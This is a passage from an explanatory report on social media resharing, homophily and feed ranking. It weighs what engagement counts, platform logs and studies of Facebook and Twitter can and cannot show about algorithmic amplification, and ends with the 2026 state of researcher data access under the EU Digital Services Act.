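where the reshares and dislikes come from the people who receive the article from that user, and κ and d are the value of one reshare and the cost of one dislike. Users cannot observe whether the article is truthful. They judge it by its reliability, which everyone can see, and by how well its message fits their own political views. In equilibrium, people who strongly agree with the article share it, people who strongly disagree dislike it and the rest ignore it. Sharing also encourages more sharing, because a user gains more from passing on an article that others are likely to reshare.

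Acemoglu and colleagues increase homophily by replacing some connections to the other side with connections to the user's own side, keeping the expected number of connections the same. This has two opposing effects. The first, which they call the discipline effect, is that users share more readily because they run less risk of public correction. The second, the circulation effect, is that the article is more likely to keep circulating among the same like-minded people and less likely to reach other communities. They prove that homophily increases sharing for articles below a certain level of reliability, where the discipline effect is stronger, and reduces it for articles above a second, higher level, where the circulation effect is stronger. The theorem does not determine whether homophily increases or reduces sharing between the two levels.

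The figures of the two-group model illustrate the discipline effect. Suppose people dislike the other side's posts with probability 0.04 and their own side's with probability 0.005. Someone on the post's side who shares it with an evenly mixed audience of thirty can expect 0.675 reshares and 0.675 dislikes. If 80% of the audience is on the same side, they can expect 0.99 reshares and 0.36 dislikes. If one dislike hurts twice as much as one reshare pleases, the social part of the payoff rises from −0.675 to +0.27, and a person who would have kept quiet may now share. At that level of homophily, raising the reshare probability on the post's side from 0.04 to 0.045 makes the cascade grow without limit.

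The two-group model never runs out of new viewers, so it has no circulation effect. Its least reliable result is therefore probably the prediction that homophily raises views on the other side from 46 to 214.

Acemoglu and colleagues' work does not show how much of this the algorithm causes. In their model, the platform's algorithm alone determines who receives an article from whom, with no separate role for friendship. A platform that wants to maximize sharing then separates the two sides completely for unreliable articles and connects everyone for reliable ones. But the theorem about homophily takes the network as given, so it also applies when the homophily comes from people's own choice of friends.

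Shaw extends the model and shows that greater homophily also strengthens people's preference for resharing news from their own side once they have seen it. This complicates the common practice of treating reshares per view as a measure of users' own taste. If a new ranking shows people's reshares to friendlier audiences, that rate may rise even though nobody's opinions have changed.

Some evidence suggests that people do think about their audience in this way. *Motivations to connect with like-minded audiences increase partisan sharing on social media* finds the effect stated in its title, drawing partly on data about news that people shared on Twitter in the United States in 2019. The wish to connect is closer to the pleasure of approval than to the fear of correction, but both affect sharing in the same direction in Acemoglu and colleagues' model.

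### Retweets stay within a party more than replies do

If people mostly reshare what they agree with but also comment on what they dislike, reshares and comments should form different networks. Conover, Ratkiewicz and colleagues (2011), in *Political Polarization on Twitter*, found such a difference in about 250,000 political tweets from the six weeks before the 2010 US midterm elections. They built one network from retweets and another from mentions, including replies. A clustering algorithm divided each network into two groups using only its links, and two of the researchers read the tweets of 1,000 users and labelled each user left, right or undecidable.

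The retweet network split along political lines into two clusters, one 93% right-leaning and the other 80% left-leaning. In the mention network, a single cluster held more than 97% of users and was about 40% left-leaning and 52% right-leaning. Conover and colleagues also compared the number of links between labelled users with the number expected if people had chosen whom to retweet or mention without regard to politics. A value of 1 in the table means the two numbers are equal. Retweet arrows run from the author to the retweeter, and mention arrows run from the writer to the person mentioned.

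| | Left → left | Left → right | Right → left | Right → right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retweets | 1.70 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 2.32 |
| Mentions | 1.23 | 0.68 | 0.77 | 1.31 |

Retweets across party lines occurred at 3% to 5% of the expected rate, and mentions at about 70%. Conover and colleagues suggest that hashtags explain part of the difference. Some users added the other side's hashtags to their tweets, and opponents who saw them replied to them but did not retweet them. Consistent with this, users whose hashtags were politically balanced exchanged more mentions with the other side.

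Conover and colleagues found a retweet network almost completely divided by party, and it formed in a chronological feed, since Twitter did not introduce a personalised ranking of the timeline until 2016. Twitter's account suggestions, "Who to Follow", had launched only weeks before the data begin, so they had little time to reshape the follow graph. This is strong evidence that one-sided resharing does not, by itself, show that a ranking is biased. Conover and colleagues did not study the follow graph, so it remains unclear how much of the split came from whom people followed and how much from what they chose to retweet.

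More recent data on replies look much like the old data on mentions. *Cross-Partisan Interactions on Twitter* (Çetinkaya, Ghafouri and colleagues, 2025) inferred users' politics from the accounts they followed and found that 34% of direct replies in a 2020 sample crossed party lines. The paper's counts imply that a little under half would have done so if people had replied without regard to party. Replies were therefore homophilous, but far less so than the retweets of 2010. The cross-party replies also tended to be more toxic.

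For *Asymmetric Dynamics of Partisan Warriors in YouTube Comments*, Lee and Kim (2026) collected 1.85 million comments on videos about Donald Trump or Kamala Harris from the two weeks after their debate in September 2024. The 11.5% of commenters who wrote on both left-leaning and right-leaning channels produced 33% of the comments, averaging about eight each, compared with two for everyone else. They were no more civil than people who stayed on one side. The 33% includes what these people wrote on channels they agreed with, so it is not the share of comments that crossed party lines. Lee and Kim gathered the comments about a month later, after moderators had probably removed some of the worst.

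A high comment count can therefore mean that a post reached many opponents or a few very active ones. It is much weaker evidence of support than a high reshare count. This doesn't always hold, though. *From Attention to Dialogue* (2026), a study of legislators' posts on Twitter, found that Republican audiences, unlike Democratic ones, favoured retweets for cross-party interaction.

Cross-party exchanges do not necessarily attract a large audience either. In *Affective and interactional polarization align across countries* (2023), a study of Twitter in nine countries, posts mentioning someone from the other side received less engagement than posts mentioning someone from the author's own side, although the difference was not statistically significant in Canada.

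Quote posts, which add the user's own remarks to a post they pass on, don't fit either pattern neatly. They give the original a new audience, as a reshare does, but the remarks can be hostile. Someone who quotes an opponent's post to mock it spreads it to their own side's network, which plain reshares of it seldom reach. Çetinkaya and colleagues left quotes out because they wanted exchanges that could become a conversation. Their review of earlier work mentions a 2021 study of tweets about Israel, in which a tweet's sentiment influenced how likely it was to draw a quote expressing the opposite opinion. An analyst who counts quotes as reshares will overstate how much support a post had, but will miss some of its reach by leaving them out.

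### Feeds without reshares

During the 2020 US election, a team led by Andrew Guess, Neil Malhotra and Jennifer Pan ran a Facebook experiment in which a random group of users saw no reshared posts from friends, groups or pages, while a control group kept the usual feed. The experiment was part of a collaboration between Meta and outside academics. It covered about 23,000 consenting users and lasted three months, according to Princeton SPIA's *Social Media, Polarization, and the 2020 Presidential Election* (2023).

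*First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (2023), a summary by the Center for Social Media and Politics, which helped lead the project, reports that political content fell by nearly 20% as a proportion of the feed and political news by more than half. Content from untrustworthy sources fell by 30.6%. Participants also clicked and reacted less. Reshares evidently carried much of the political news that people saw on Facebook in 2020.

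The balance between the two sides hardly changed. *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) breaks down the two groups' feeds by the political leaning of the source.

| Source of the content | Usual feed | Feed without reshares |
|---|---|---|
| Like-minded | 53.7% | 51.1% |
| Politically moderate | 22.6% | 26.2% |
| From the other side | 20.7% | 19.7% |

Like-minded content was about 2.6 times as common as content from the other side in both feeds, so removing reshares did little to change which side's friends, pages and groups people heard from. The two-group model might have led one to expect reshares to be much more one-sided than the rest of the feed. But these figures cover all content, most of which had nothing to do with politics, and they classify posts by source rather than message, so a recipe reshared by a conservative friend counts as conservative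 content. They don't show whether reshared political posts were more one-sided than other political posts.

The experiment found no detectable effect on political polarisation or other political attitudes. People without reshares did know less about the news, probably because reshares had brought them more trustworthy than untrustworthy news. Removing reshares still had a large effect on what people saw, so one cannot infer from a change in people's feeds that their opinions changed too, at least over three months in the middle of a heated campaign.

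These results measure the effect of removing reshares, not the effect of the ranking, because Facebook's algorithm ordered the posts in both experimental groups. When reshares were removed, the algorithm filled the space with other content. The share of the feed that came from friends fell by 10 percentage points, while the share from Facebook groups rose by 8 and the share from pages by 2. The chronological-feed experiments run at the same time changed the ranking but kept reshares.

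The experiment also doesn't show what would happen if Facebook abolished resharing, because the participants were a tiny part of the network and everyone around them could still reshare. In the two-group model, the researchers removed reshared posts from a few people's screens but left the matrix unchanged for the rest of the population. If nobody could reshare, pages might post differently, and people might copy and paste what they wanted to pass on.

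The amount of political news that reshares carry has probably changed since 2020. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) reports that user reactions to posts by 40 news organisations fell by 78% between 2021 and 2024, while reactions to pages unrelated to news rose. In 2025 Meta reversed its policy of demoting news, and reactions to news posts then recovered. Reactions measure visibility only indirectly, but a change of that size makes the 2020 figures a poor guide to today's Feed.

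### What reshare counts miss

González-Bailón and colleagues reconstructed Facebook's 2020 cascades as trees, with the original post at the root and a branch for each click on the reshare button. They measured each tree's shape by its structural virality, the average number of steps between any two posts in the tree. In their illustration, a post that nine people reshared directly has a structural virality of 1.8, and another, with 99 reshares in chains up to 12 steps long, has one of 7.7. The compounding in the two-group model takes several steps, but most real cascades had few. Even among posts with at least 100 reshares, most trees were fewer than five steps deep.

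Among these more widely reshared posts, 24.4% of those that began on a page reached 100,000 views, compared with 8.2% of those that began with an ordinary user. Nearly equal shares reached a million views, at 1.8% of page posts and 1.9% of user posts. An ordinary user's post could occasionally get as many views as a page's, but it needed other people's reshares to do so.

The number of reshares doesn't reliably show how many people saw a post. Suppose 200,000 people see a video on a party's page, and 100 of them reshare it to 30 friends each. The video gets about 203,000 views. A tenant's post that starts with 30 views and also gets 100 reshares, each to 30 friends, gets about 3,000. As the Annenberg School for Communication's *One Billion Posts, One Election* explains, most people online view posts but rarely publish or reshare them, so reshare counts leave out nearly all of a post's audience.

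Studies of viral posts alone miss much of the exposure. Posts with at least 100 reshares made up 1.2% of the roughly one billion trees but received 54.5% of the views. The other 45.5% went to posts with fewer reshares, and the data exclude posts that nobody reshared.

Long reshare chains may result from a platform's rules as well as from a homophilous friend network, so it is unsafe to treat them as a sign of homophily and short, wide trees as a sign of the platform's push. On Facebook in 2020, ordinary users started 89% of the roughly 114,000 large trees of content that fact-checkers had rated false, and these trees were deeper than other trees of the same size. Like-minded friends who trusted one another would produce that pattern. But Facebook also reduced the visibility of pages and groups that repeatedly posted misinformation, and did not apply the same penalty to users until 2021. González-Bailón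 and colleagues consider this difference in enforcement the simplest explanation. The penalty may have led to longer chains by making it harder to spread misinformation through pages and groups.

Facebook took emergency measures around the election. González-Bailón and colleagues identify October 9 to December 10, 2020 as a period of intense intervention, which included a "virality circuit breaker" to slow the spread of misinformation. Cascades shrank during that period, which overlapped with the experiment that removed reshares. The experiment may therefore have understated how much content reshares spread in a normal month.

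For privacy reasons, Meta did not give the academic researchers access to the friend network, so they could not test whether homophilous parts of it produced larger cascades. They also state that their data, a complete record of who reshared what with view counts, cannot separate the effects of follower numbers, posting activity, algorithmic ranking and moderation. Reshare trees are even less informative about today's Feed, where a recommended post can reach a large audience without being reshared.

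## Why engagement counts cannot show what the algorithm did

Suppose the party's video about rents has about 30 reshares, and a researcher outside Meta wants to know whether the ranking promoted it. She can see the reshares, likes and comments, but not who was shown the video. So she has to infer the cause from the counts, and several different causes produce the same counts.

### What causes what

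Nadia's political leaning shapes whom she befriends, which pages she subscribes to and which posts she wants to share. Her inventory comes from her friends and subscriptions, apart from any recommended posts. The ranking, trained on her past clicks, likes and viewing time, selects posts from this inventory and so shapes her exposure. If she sees the video and wants to share it, she reshares it, which adds it to her friends' inventories and adds the reshare to the data used to train future rankings.

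| Part of the diagram | What it directly affects | What an outside researcher can see |
|---|---|---|
| Political leaning | Friendships, subscriptions, wish to share | Nothing directly; she can guess it from public follows and posts |
| Friendships and subscriptions | Inventory | Little on Facebook, more on X |
| Wish to share | Next behaviour | Nothing |
| Past behaviour | Ranking | Public posts, comments and reshares, but not clicks or viewing time |
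| Ranking | Exposure | Published code at most, not the scores |
| Exposure | Next behaviour | At most a post's total views |
| Next behaviour | Friends' inventories, later ranking | Public counts |

The researcher wants to know how the ranking affects exposure, but most of her data are the engagement counts in the last row. Political leaning affects those counts through what users want to share, whom they follow, and the ranking, which learned from behaviour that leaning had shaped. A ranking with no information about parties can therefore still show Nadia more posts from her own side.

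### Two networks with the same reshare count

The two-group model of resharing can be applied to two invented networks. In the first, 80% of a person's contacts are on that person's own side, and each share gets 30 views. In the second, contacts are evenly split between the sides, but the feed's ranking raises the views per share to 43. People reshare at the same rates in both networks.

| | Homophilous network | Mixed network with a stronger push |
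|---|---|---|
| Same-side contacts | 80% | 50% |
| Views per share | 30 | 43 |
| Expected sharers | 32.5 | 30.8 |
| Expected views | 975 | 1,323 |
| Share of views on the other side | 22% | 50% |

The number of reshares a single post gets varies by chance far more than the difference between 32.5 and 30.8, so the researcher could not tell which network she was looking at. Yet the answer to her question depends on the network. Compared with a baseline ranking that gives 30 views per share, the actual ranking added nothing in the homophilous network. In the mixed network, the video would have had only 92 views under the baseline, so the actual ranking added 93% of its exposure.

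A total view count would be of limited help. Dividing views by sharers gives 30 in one network and 43 in the other, but the baseline ranking would also give 43 if people had 43% more friends.

Knowing the sharers' politics isn't enough either. About 3% of sharers are on the other side in the homophilous network, compared with 11% in the mixed one. But suppose people in the mixed network reshared the other side's posts with probability 0.0014 instead of 0.005, and each share got 46.8 views. The model then gives about 32 sharers, 3% of them on the other side, just as in the homophilous network. To rule this out, the researcher would need to know how many people on each side saw the video and didn't share it.

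Views by political side would distinguish the two networks in the table. Shaw used data of this kind, a Meta dataset of monthly views and shares of web links on Facebook from 2017 to 2019, divided among five political groups of users. But even these figures would not show why 78% of the views were on one side. Nadia's friends might lean that way, or the ranking might have selected her allies from a mixed friend list.

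### Why a complete record of friends and reshares is not enough

Shalizi and Thomas (2010) prove in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies* that even a complete record of friendships and reshares, with the time of each, cannot in general show that one person's reshares cause another's. For example, a researcher might see in such a record that Nadia tends to share things shortly after her school friend does, but she could not generally conclude that his reshares cause hers.

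Call Nadia i and her friend j. Each has a lasting trait X that nobody has recorded, such as how strongly they feel about rents. A is 1 if Nadia counts him as a friend. Y_j(t−1) is whether he shared something yesterday, and Y_i(t) is whether she shares it today. The trait affects both friendship and sharing, and his sharing can affect hers only if they are friends. Besides any direct influence, the two acts of sharing are then connected by the path

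Y_j(t−1) ← X_j → A ← X_i → Y_i(t).

What a user shares is evidence about his traits. Because friends tend to be alike, his traits are evidence about his friend's traits, which help predict what she will share. Their sharing is therefore correlated even if he has no influence on her. Their traits are correlated because the researcher looks only at pairs who are friends, and friendship depends on both people's traits.

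An invented example shows how large this bias can be. Suppose half of the party's supporters are keen on rent control, and 80% of their friendships join people of the same type. Keen supporters share the video with probability 0.4 and the rest with probability 0.05, and nobody influences anybody. A supporter whose friend has shared the video then shares it with probability 0.31, compared with 0.20 if the friend hasn't. It looks as if a friend's sharing makes a supporter about 50% more likely to share. Controlling for party doesn't remove this difference, since everyone in the example supports the same one. If the researcher could see who is keen on rent control, the difference would disappear within each type.

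The effect of one friend's sharing on the other's is unidentifiable, meaning that different causal processes can produce exactly the same data, so a larger sample doesn't help. Shalizi and Thomas show that a trait affecting both friendship and sharing still confounds the estimate even if the researcher controls for both people's earlier behaviour, lets friendships change over time or assumes that all the relationships are linear. The confounding disappears if the researcher can observe everything in the trait that affects sharing, or everything in it that affects friendship.

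Shalizi and Thomas also show that a popular test for influence can give a positive result when there is none. The test uses one-sided friendships. If Nadia names someone as a friend but he doesn't name her, influence should run mainly from him to her, and the data should show that asymmetry. Shalizi and Thomas simulated 5,000 networks in which nobody influenced anybody, and the expected asymmetry still appeared in about 77% of them. An unbiased comparison would have shown it in about half.

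The opposite mistake is also possible. In another of their simulations, people copied randomly chosen contacts in a network where similar people tended to be connected. Group membership had no effect on anyone's choice, yet one choice became associated with one group, and the association reversed later in the same run. A slogan or joke can therefore look partisan just because it happened to catch on among friends on one side.

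### How the proof applies to ranking

Shalizi and Thomas's proof about influence between friends applies directly to the knock-on effects of ranking. To calculate V(r′, g), the impressions under an alternative ranking r′ with the same follow graph, a researcher needs to know how many further reshares each reshare causes, and the proof shows that this number cannot be determined.

A similar problem affects any comparison between people who saw a post and people who didn't. Nadia's hidden trait shaped her past behaviour, which led the algorithm to rank the party's posts higher in her feed, and the same trait makes her keen to share them. Users who are shown the party's posts were therefore already more inclined to share them than users who aren't.

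Unlike friendships, which form for reasons nobody wrote down, a ranking depends only on what the platform has recorded. A researcher who has the ranking scores can compare users with equal scores, which removes confounding through the ranking. She still needs some of those users to have seen the post and others not, and she has to account for Nadia's decisions about when to open the app and how far to scroll.

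The proof also doesn't prevent a platform from reordering a stored inventory under r′ to see which posts would have ranked highest, since that calculation doesn't depend on anyone's reaction. It doesn't apply to experiments either, because randomising the feed breaks the link between hidden traits and exposure.

### How far statistical adjustment helps

Even when an effect is unidentifiable in theory, the error can be small in practice. In *Distinguishing influence-based contagion from homophily-driven diffusion in dynamic networks*, Aral, Muchnik and Sundararajan (2009) studied 27.4 million users of Yahoo's instant messenger over the five months after Yahoo launched a mobile service in July 2007. They matched each user who had a friend on the mobile service with a user who had no such friend but was equally likely to have one, based on 46 characteristics that included the kinds of web pages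 people read.

In the first two weeks, people with at least one friend on the service were nine times as likely to adopt it as randomly chosen users without one, but only about three times as likely as matched users. Overall, estimates of influence that ignored homophily were three to seven times as large as those from matching, an overestimate that Aral and colleagues put at 300% to 700%. After matching, influence could explain at most 49.8% of adoptions by people who had a friend on the service.

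That figure is an upper bound because friends may be alike in ways the 46 characteristics don't capture. Aral and colleagues add that friends may have seen the same advertisements, a problem that *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017) calls environmental confounding. A feed ranking can also cause it. If the ranking shows the party's video to a group of similar friends, their reshares will cluster as though they had persuaded one another.

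The overestimate was largest soon after launch, when the people adopting the service were most alike. The early hours of a political post's spread may be misleading in the same way, since the first people to share it are probably its most committed supporters.

Aral and colleagues had no experiment to check their estimates against, but Eckles and Bakshy (2017) did in *Bias and high-dimensional adjustment in observational studies of peer effects*. They used an experiment, first published in 2012, in which Facebook randomly withheld News Feed stories about friends sharing particular links. Users shared a link 0.130% of the time when they saw the story about a friend sharing it, and 0.019% of the time when Facebook withheld the story. Exposure therefore made sharing 6.8 times as likely, and about one in seven of the shares by users who saw the story would have happened without it.

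Eckles and Bakshy then replaced the randomised control group with people who hadn't seen a friend share the link, as a researcher without an experiment would have to, and tried different adjustments.

| What the estimate adjusts for | How many times as likely exposure makes sharing | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 28.5 | 320% |
| Age and gender | about 22 | 231% |
| Age, gender and general activity on Facebook | 20.0 | 195% |
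| Age, gender and past shares from the same website | 8.9 | 31% |
| All 3,719 variables, including past shares from every website in the data | 7.4 | just under 10% |
| Randomised experiment | 6.8 | – |

Adjusting for demographics barely reduced the error, while adjusting for a single measure of closely related past behaviour removed most of it. Easley, Patacchini and colleagues (2020), in *Multidimensional diffusion processes in dynamic online networks*, found something similar without an experiment. Matching people on preferences inferred from their earlier choices lowered the estimated influence more than matching them on the choices themselves or on other observed traits.

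This is encouraging for researchers with detailed histories of established behaviour. But for the fifth of websites that were least popular before the experiment, every estimate in Eckles and Bakshy's comparison had about the same bias, because few users had shared from them before. A new party or a page created for one campaign would pose the same problem. Eckles and Bakshy's success also depended on Facebook's record of who had seen what. A researcher with only public counts couldn't calculate even the unadjusted figure of 28.5.

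### Four missing records

Each record that an outsider lacks leads to a different mistake.

| Missing record | Likely mistake without it |
|---|---|
| Impressions, by users' political side | Treating a widely seen post that few people reshared as unimportant, or a difference in reach as a difference in appeal |
| Inventory | Blaming the ranking for a one-sided feed when the available posts were just as one-sided, or for a fall in views when a party posted less |
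| Ranking scores, including penalties | Mistaking a demotion for a lack of public interest, or a boost for popularity |
| Follow graph | Crediting the algorithm with exposure that came through friends and subscriptions, or the reverse |

González-Bailón and colleagues write that no earlier study of how posts spread through online networks had data on who viewed them. Studies of Twitter also had to guess how posts passed from user to user, because Twitter's data linked each retweet only to the original post, even when the user had found it through someone else's retweet.

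None of these records can substitute for another. An impression log shows that Nadia saw the video but not which posts it displaced. Without that log, a researcher who had her follow graph and inventory would know which posts the feed could have shown her but not which ones it showed.

### What researchers can obtain in late 2026

Public data have become harder to collect. *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access* (Boutopoulou, 2026) reports that Twitter withdrew its free research interface in 2023 and that Meta closed CrowdTangle, a widely used tool for tracking public posts, in 2024. Meta replaced CrowdTangle with the Meta Content Library, a searchable collection of public posts for approved researchers.

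Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act gives researchers who study risks to the EU two legal routes to data from the largest platforms. *Vetted Researcher Data Access*, a guide from the Irish media regulator Coimisiún na Meán, explains both. Under Article 40(12), researchers apply directly to a platform for publicly accessible data, for example through a content library or an interface for public posts. This can improve the engagement counts available for X or Facebook, but it doesn't provide individual users' impressions, inventories or ranking scores, because those aren't public.

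Even this access is disputed. The European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026) reports that enforcing the duty to provide public data has already led to a fine for X. In December 2025, Democracy Reporting International (2025) called for a review of whether Meta's and TikTok's access conditions were proportionate.

The other route, under Article 40(4), matters more for measuring amplification. It lets vetted researchers request non-public data, including exposure logs and moderation records (Ohme and Seiling, 2026, *Finally, Access*). The research must concern systemic risks, which include negative effects on civic discourse and elections, according to Peers's summary of the law in *Digital Services Act* (2026). A study of how a ranking treats political parties should therefore qualify.

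Applicants must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, show that they need the data they request and protect it. National regulators assess the applications, and the Irish regulator makes the final decision for platforms established in Ireland. Brandstätter (2026) reports in *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* that the process began in October 2025. By 19 May 2026, regulators had received 49 applications.

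They had approved none by 16 September 2026, according to a conference talk by Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS. Bruns (2026) wrote up the talk that day in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act*. Weller said that applicants have to guess what data a platform holds, because the catalogues that platforms must publish are still superficial. A study of both Facebook and X needs a separate application for each. Platforms can suggest in their catalogues how researchers should access the data, but the European Commission's detailed rules leave that decision to the regulator. In *If at first you don’t succeed*, Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026) describe their own rejected request so that other applicants can learn from it.

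As of mid-September 2026, the law gave researchers a way to get some of the missing records, but nobody had yet obtained them that way. Researchers still depend on a platform's cooperation or must collect exposure data from users themselves.

### Signs of an unsupported claim

Some warning signs are visible without any statistical training:

- The claim is about what the algorithm "showed" or "pushed", but all the evidence is reshares, likes or comments.
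- The author points to a one-sided network of reshares as proof of a biased ranking. Twitter's retweets were almost completely divided by party in 2010, when the feed was chronological.
- The author compares a party's engagement with a rival's and assumes that both have equally large, active and like-minded followings.
- A study says that it "controlled for homophily" but adjusted only for age, gender or party.
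- The case rests on one viral post, or on a few that the author chose because they went viral.
- The author concludes from engagement counts that the algorithm did nothing and that people simply share what they like. The homophilous network and the mixed one had nearly the same number of reshares, so the counts support this claim no better than the opposite one.

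## Tracing exposure step by step in platform logs

Facebook's own researchers have most of the records that outsiders lack. For each user, they can list the news stories that friends and pages supplied (the inventory), the stories that appeared on screen and the stories the user clicked. They can then measure the political make-up of the news at each step, starting with everything shared on the platform, and see where it changes. If a quarter of the political stories in Nadia's inventory come from the other side but only a fifth of those in her feed do, the share fell between the inventory and the screen, where the ranking operates.

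### Liberals and conservatives on Facebook in 2014

*Exposure to ideologically diverse news and opinion on Facebook* (Bakshy, Messing and Adamic, 2015), a study by three Facebook employees, applied this method to 10.1 million active US users who stated their politics in their profiles. It examined links to hard news, such as politics and world affairs, that these users' friends shared between July 2014 and January 2015. It scored each of the 226,000 stories by the average stated ideology of the people who shared it. A story was cross-cutting for a user if its score leaned towards the other side. Because the score is based on who shared a story rather than on its text, a neutral report that only liberals shared would count as liberal.

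These users had 3.8 billion chances to see a hard news story shared by friends. The stories appeared on screen 903 million times, and users clicked on them 59 million times. The team's blog post, *Exposure to Diverse Information on Facebook* (2015), gives the proportion of cross-cutting stories at each step.

| Hard news stories | Cross-cutting share for liberals | Cross-cutting share for conservatives |
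|---|---|---|
| Shared by random users | about 45% | about 40% |
| Shared by the user's friends | 23% | 34% |
| Seen in the feed | 22% | 33% |
| Clicked | 20% | 29% |

The paper gives 24% and 35% for friends' shares. A one-point discrepancy is as large as the effect of the whole ranking step, so these rounded percentages are too coarse to measure that effect. A better measure is the chance that a story in the inventory reached the screen. For liberals, this chance was 8% lower for cross-cutting stories than for stories from their own side, and for conservatives 5% lower.

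A hypothetical liberal user has friends who share 1,000 stories, 230 of them cross-cutting. About 24% of all stories in the data reached the screen, so selection that treated both sides equally would show this user about 55 of the 230. Ranking makes cross-cutting stories 8% less likely to appear, so the user sees about 51, along with 185 stories from their own side. Ranking therefore removes about four cross-cutting stories and lowers the cross-cutting share from 23% to just under 22%.

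The network step was 22 percentage points for liberals and 6 for conservatives. Homophily is only part of the reason. Of the friends who stated their politics, 20% were conservative for the typical liberal and 18% were liberal for the typical conservative. Conservatives still received much more cross-cutting news, because more of their friends shared stories from the liberal side. The network step therefore measures what friends chose to share as well as who the friends were.

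At the last step, liberals were 6% less likely to click a cross-cutting story in their feed than one from their own side, and conservatives 17% less likely. A summary that *Science* printed with the article gives much larger effects, about 15% for the ranking and 70% for clicks, but the article's own results don't support those figures.

### Choice or algorithm

Bakshy and colleagues concluded that individual choices did more than algorithms to limit people's exposure to challenging content. Christian Sandvig, a communication scholar, objected in Social Media Collective's *The Facebook “It’s Not Our Fault” Study* (2015) that the two effects can't be weighed against each other. Users choose only from what the algorithm has already filtered, he argued. Fortune (2015) reported a similar objection, that the two effects accumulate.

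The steps can be compared even though they happen in sequence, because each multiplies the ratio of cross-cutting to own-side stories by some factor. The step that reduces the ratio more has the larger effect. By this measure, the conclusion holds for conservatives, whose clicks had a larger effect than the ranking (17% against 5%), but not for liberals, for whom the ranking had the larger effect (8% against 6%).

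The comparison also misses part of the ranking's influence. A link at the top of the feed was about 10% to 15% more likely to get a click than the same link in 40th place, according to Sandvig's reading of the paper's supplement. A ranking can therefore reduce clicks on a cross-cutting story by placing it low in the feed, even if it still reaches the user's screen. Bakshy and colleagues adjusted the click figures for position, so this effect isn't attributed to users, but it isn't attributed to the ranking either, because the ranking measure covers only whether the story reached the screen.

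Clicks also come after the impression, and someone who ignores a link may still have read its headline and summary. The ranking's share of exposure should therefore be judged against the network's. For news from friends in 2014, the network mattered more on both the left and the right.

It is less certain whether this result applies to other users. Eszter Hargittai (2015), in *Why doesn’t Science publish important methods info prominently?*, pointed out that only 9% of adult US users stated their politics, and that Facebook could place only 46% of their answers on a left–right scale. That leaves about 4% of users, and the study included only those who also logged in at least four days a week. People who announce their politics probably read political news differently from everyone else.

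In a follow-up post, *Ideologically diverse news, an agenda for future research* (2015), the Facebook team replied that the 10.1 million people were 25% of active US adults. The two percentages have different denominators, since the team's figure implies a total of about 40 million people, while Sandvig counted 200 million or more Americans who had used Facebook. The study is therefore good evidence about frequent users who declare their politics. Preliminary results in the team's post suggest that people with weaker stated views had more cross-cutting news at every step. The levels in the table are probably too low for the average user, but it is hard to say whether the ranking step would be larger or smaller.

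### Segregation among 208 million users in 2020

The collaboration between Meta and outside academics that ran the no-reshares experiment repeated this exercise on a much larger scale around the 2020 US election. *Asymmetric Ideological Segregation In Exposure To Political News on Facebook* (González-Bailón, Lazer and colleagues, 2023) used aggregated data on 208 million US users. Meta employees ran the analyses on the raw data (CITAP, *The 2020 election on Facebook*). The study covered friends, pages and groups, whereas the 2014 data covered only friends.

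Iyer describes how the team counted three audiences between September 2020 and February 2021 for each of 640,000 political news stories and the 35,000 websites that published them. The potential audience was everyone who could have seen the story because it was in their inventory. The exposed audience was everyone who had it on their screen, and the engaged audience was everyone who clicked, reacted, commented or reshared. Facebook did not yet add strangers' posts to the Feed, so the potential audience depended only on the follow graph.

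To compare the audiences, the team used a segregation index based on work by the economists Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro. Let c_j and l_j be the numbers of conservatives and liberals in the audience of source j, let C and L be the sums of these numbers over all sources, and let s_j = c_j / (c_j + l_j) be the conservative share of that source's audience. Then

segregation = Σ (c_j / C) × s_j − Σ (l_j / L) × s_j.

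The first term is the conservative share of the audience at the typical source a conservative sees, and the second is the same share for a liberal. The index is 0 if both sides see the same sources in the same proportions, and 1 if they have no source in common. With sources grouped by website, the index for the exposed audience was about 0.35. It would have that value if a conservative's typical website had an audience that was 65% conservative and a liberal's had one that was 30% conservative. The index was lower for the potential audience and higher for the engaged audience, which González-Bailón and colleagues took as evidence that both the ranking and users' own behaviour add to segregation.

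News from pages and groups was much more segregated than news from friends. David Lazer, one of the project's leaders, explains in Northeastern University's *Democrats and Republicans consume very different news content on Facebook, researcher says* that people keep friends they disagree with but pick pages and groups that match their preferences. The 2014 study left out pages and groups, so it probably made inventories look more mixed than they were.

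Misinformation followed a different pattern. Its audience was already segregated at the inventory stage, and Iyer reports that neither the ranking nor users' engagement made this worse.

### One website with two separate audiences

Solomon Messing, a co-author of the 2014 study who had since left Facebook, disputed the finding about the ranking. In a letter to *Science*, *Are algorithmic bias claims supported?* (2023), he pointed out that segregation rises between the potential and exposed audiences when stories are grouped by website, but does not differ meaningfully between them when each story is counted separately.

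The index can change depending on whether views are grouped by website or by story. In a hypothetical case, a video site carries two political clips. A thousand liberals and no conservatives see one, and a thousand conservatives and no liberals see the other. Grouped by website, the audience is half conservative for everyone, so the index is 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. Grouped by story, conservatives see a clip with an entirely conservative audience and liberals see one with no conservatives in its audience, so the index is 1 − 0 = 1. The website figure suggests perfect mixing even though the two groups saw none of the same clips.

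This alone would make the index too low at every step without creating a false rise between steps. A false rise can occur only if the ranking changes the mix of websites. Suppose there is also a liberal site that only liberals see and a conservative site that only conservatives see. In the inventories, everyone gets half their stories from the video site and half from their own side's site. The ranking then demotes the video site for everyone, perhaps because its clips load slowly, until it supplies only a fifth of what people see.

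| | Index by website | Index by story |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory, half from the video site | 0.5 | 1 |
| Feed, a fifth from the video site | 0.8 | 1 |

The website index jumps although no story's audience has become more one-sided. The story index has no room to rise here, but the same thing happens when it does. If each story's audience were 90% from one side, the website index would go from 0.32 to 0.51 and the story index would stay at 0.64. In a longer essay, *Disaggregating 'Ideological Segregation'* (2023), Messing suggests that something like this may have happened in 2020, with links to mixed sites such as YouTube, Reddit and Twitter doing worse in the ranking than other links. He does not test this.

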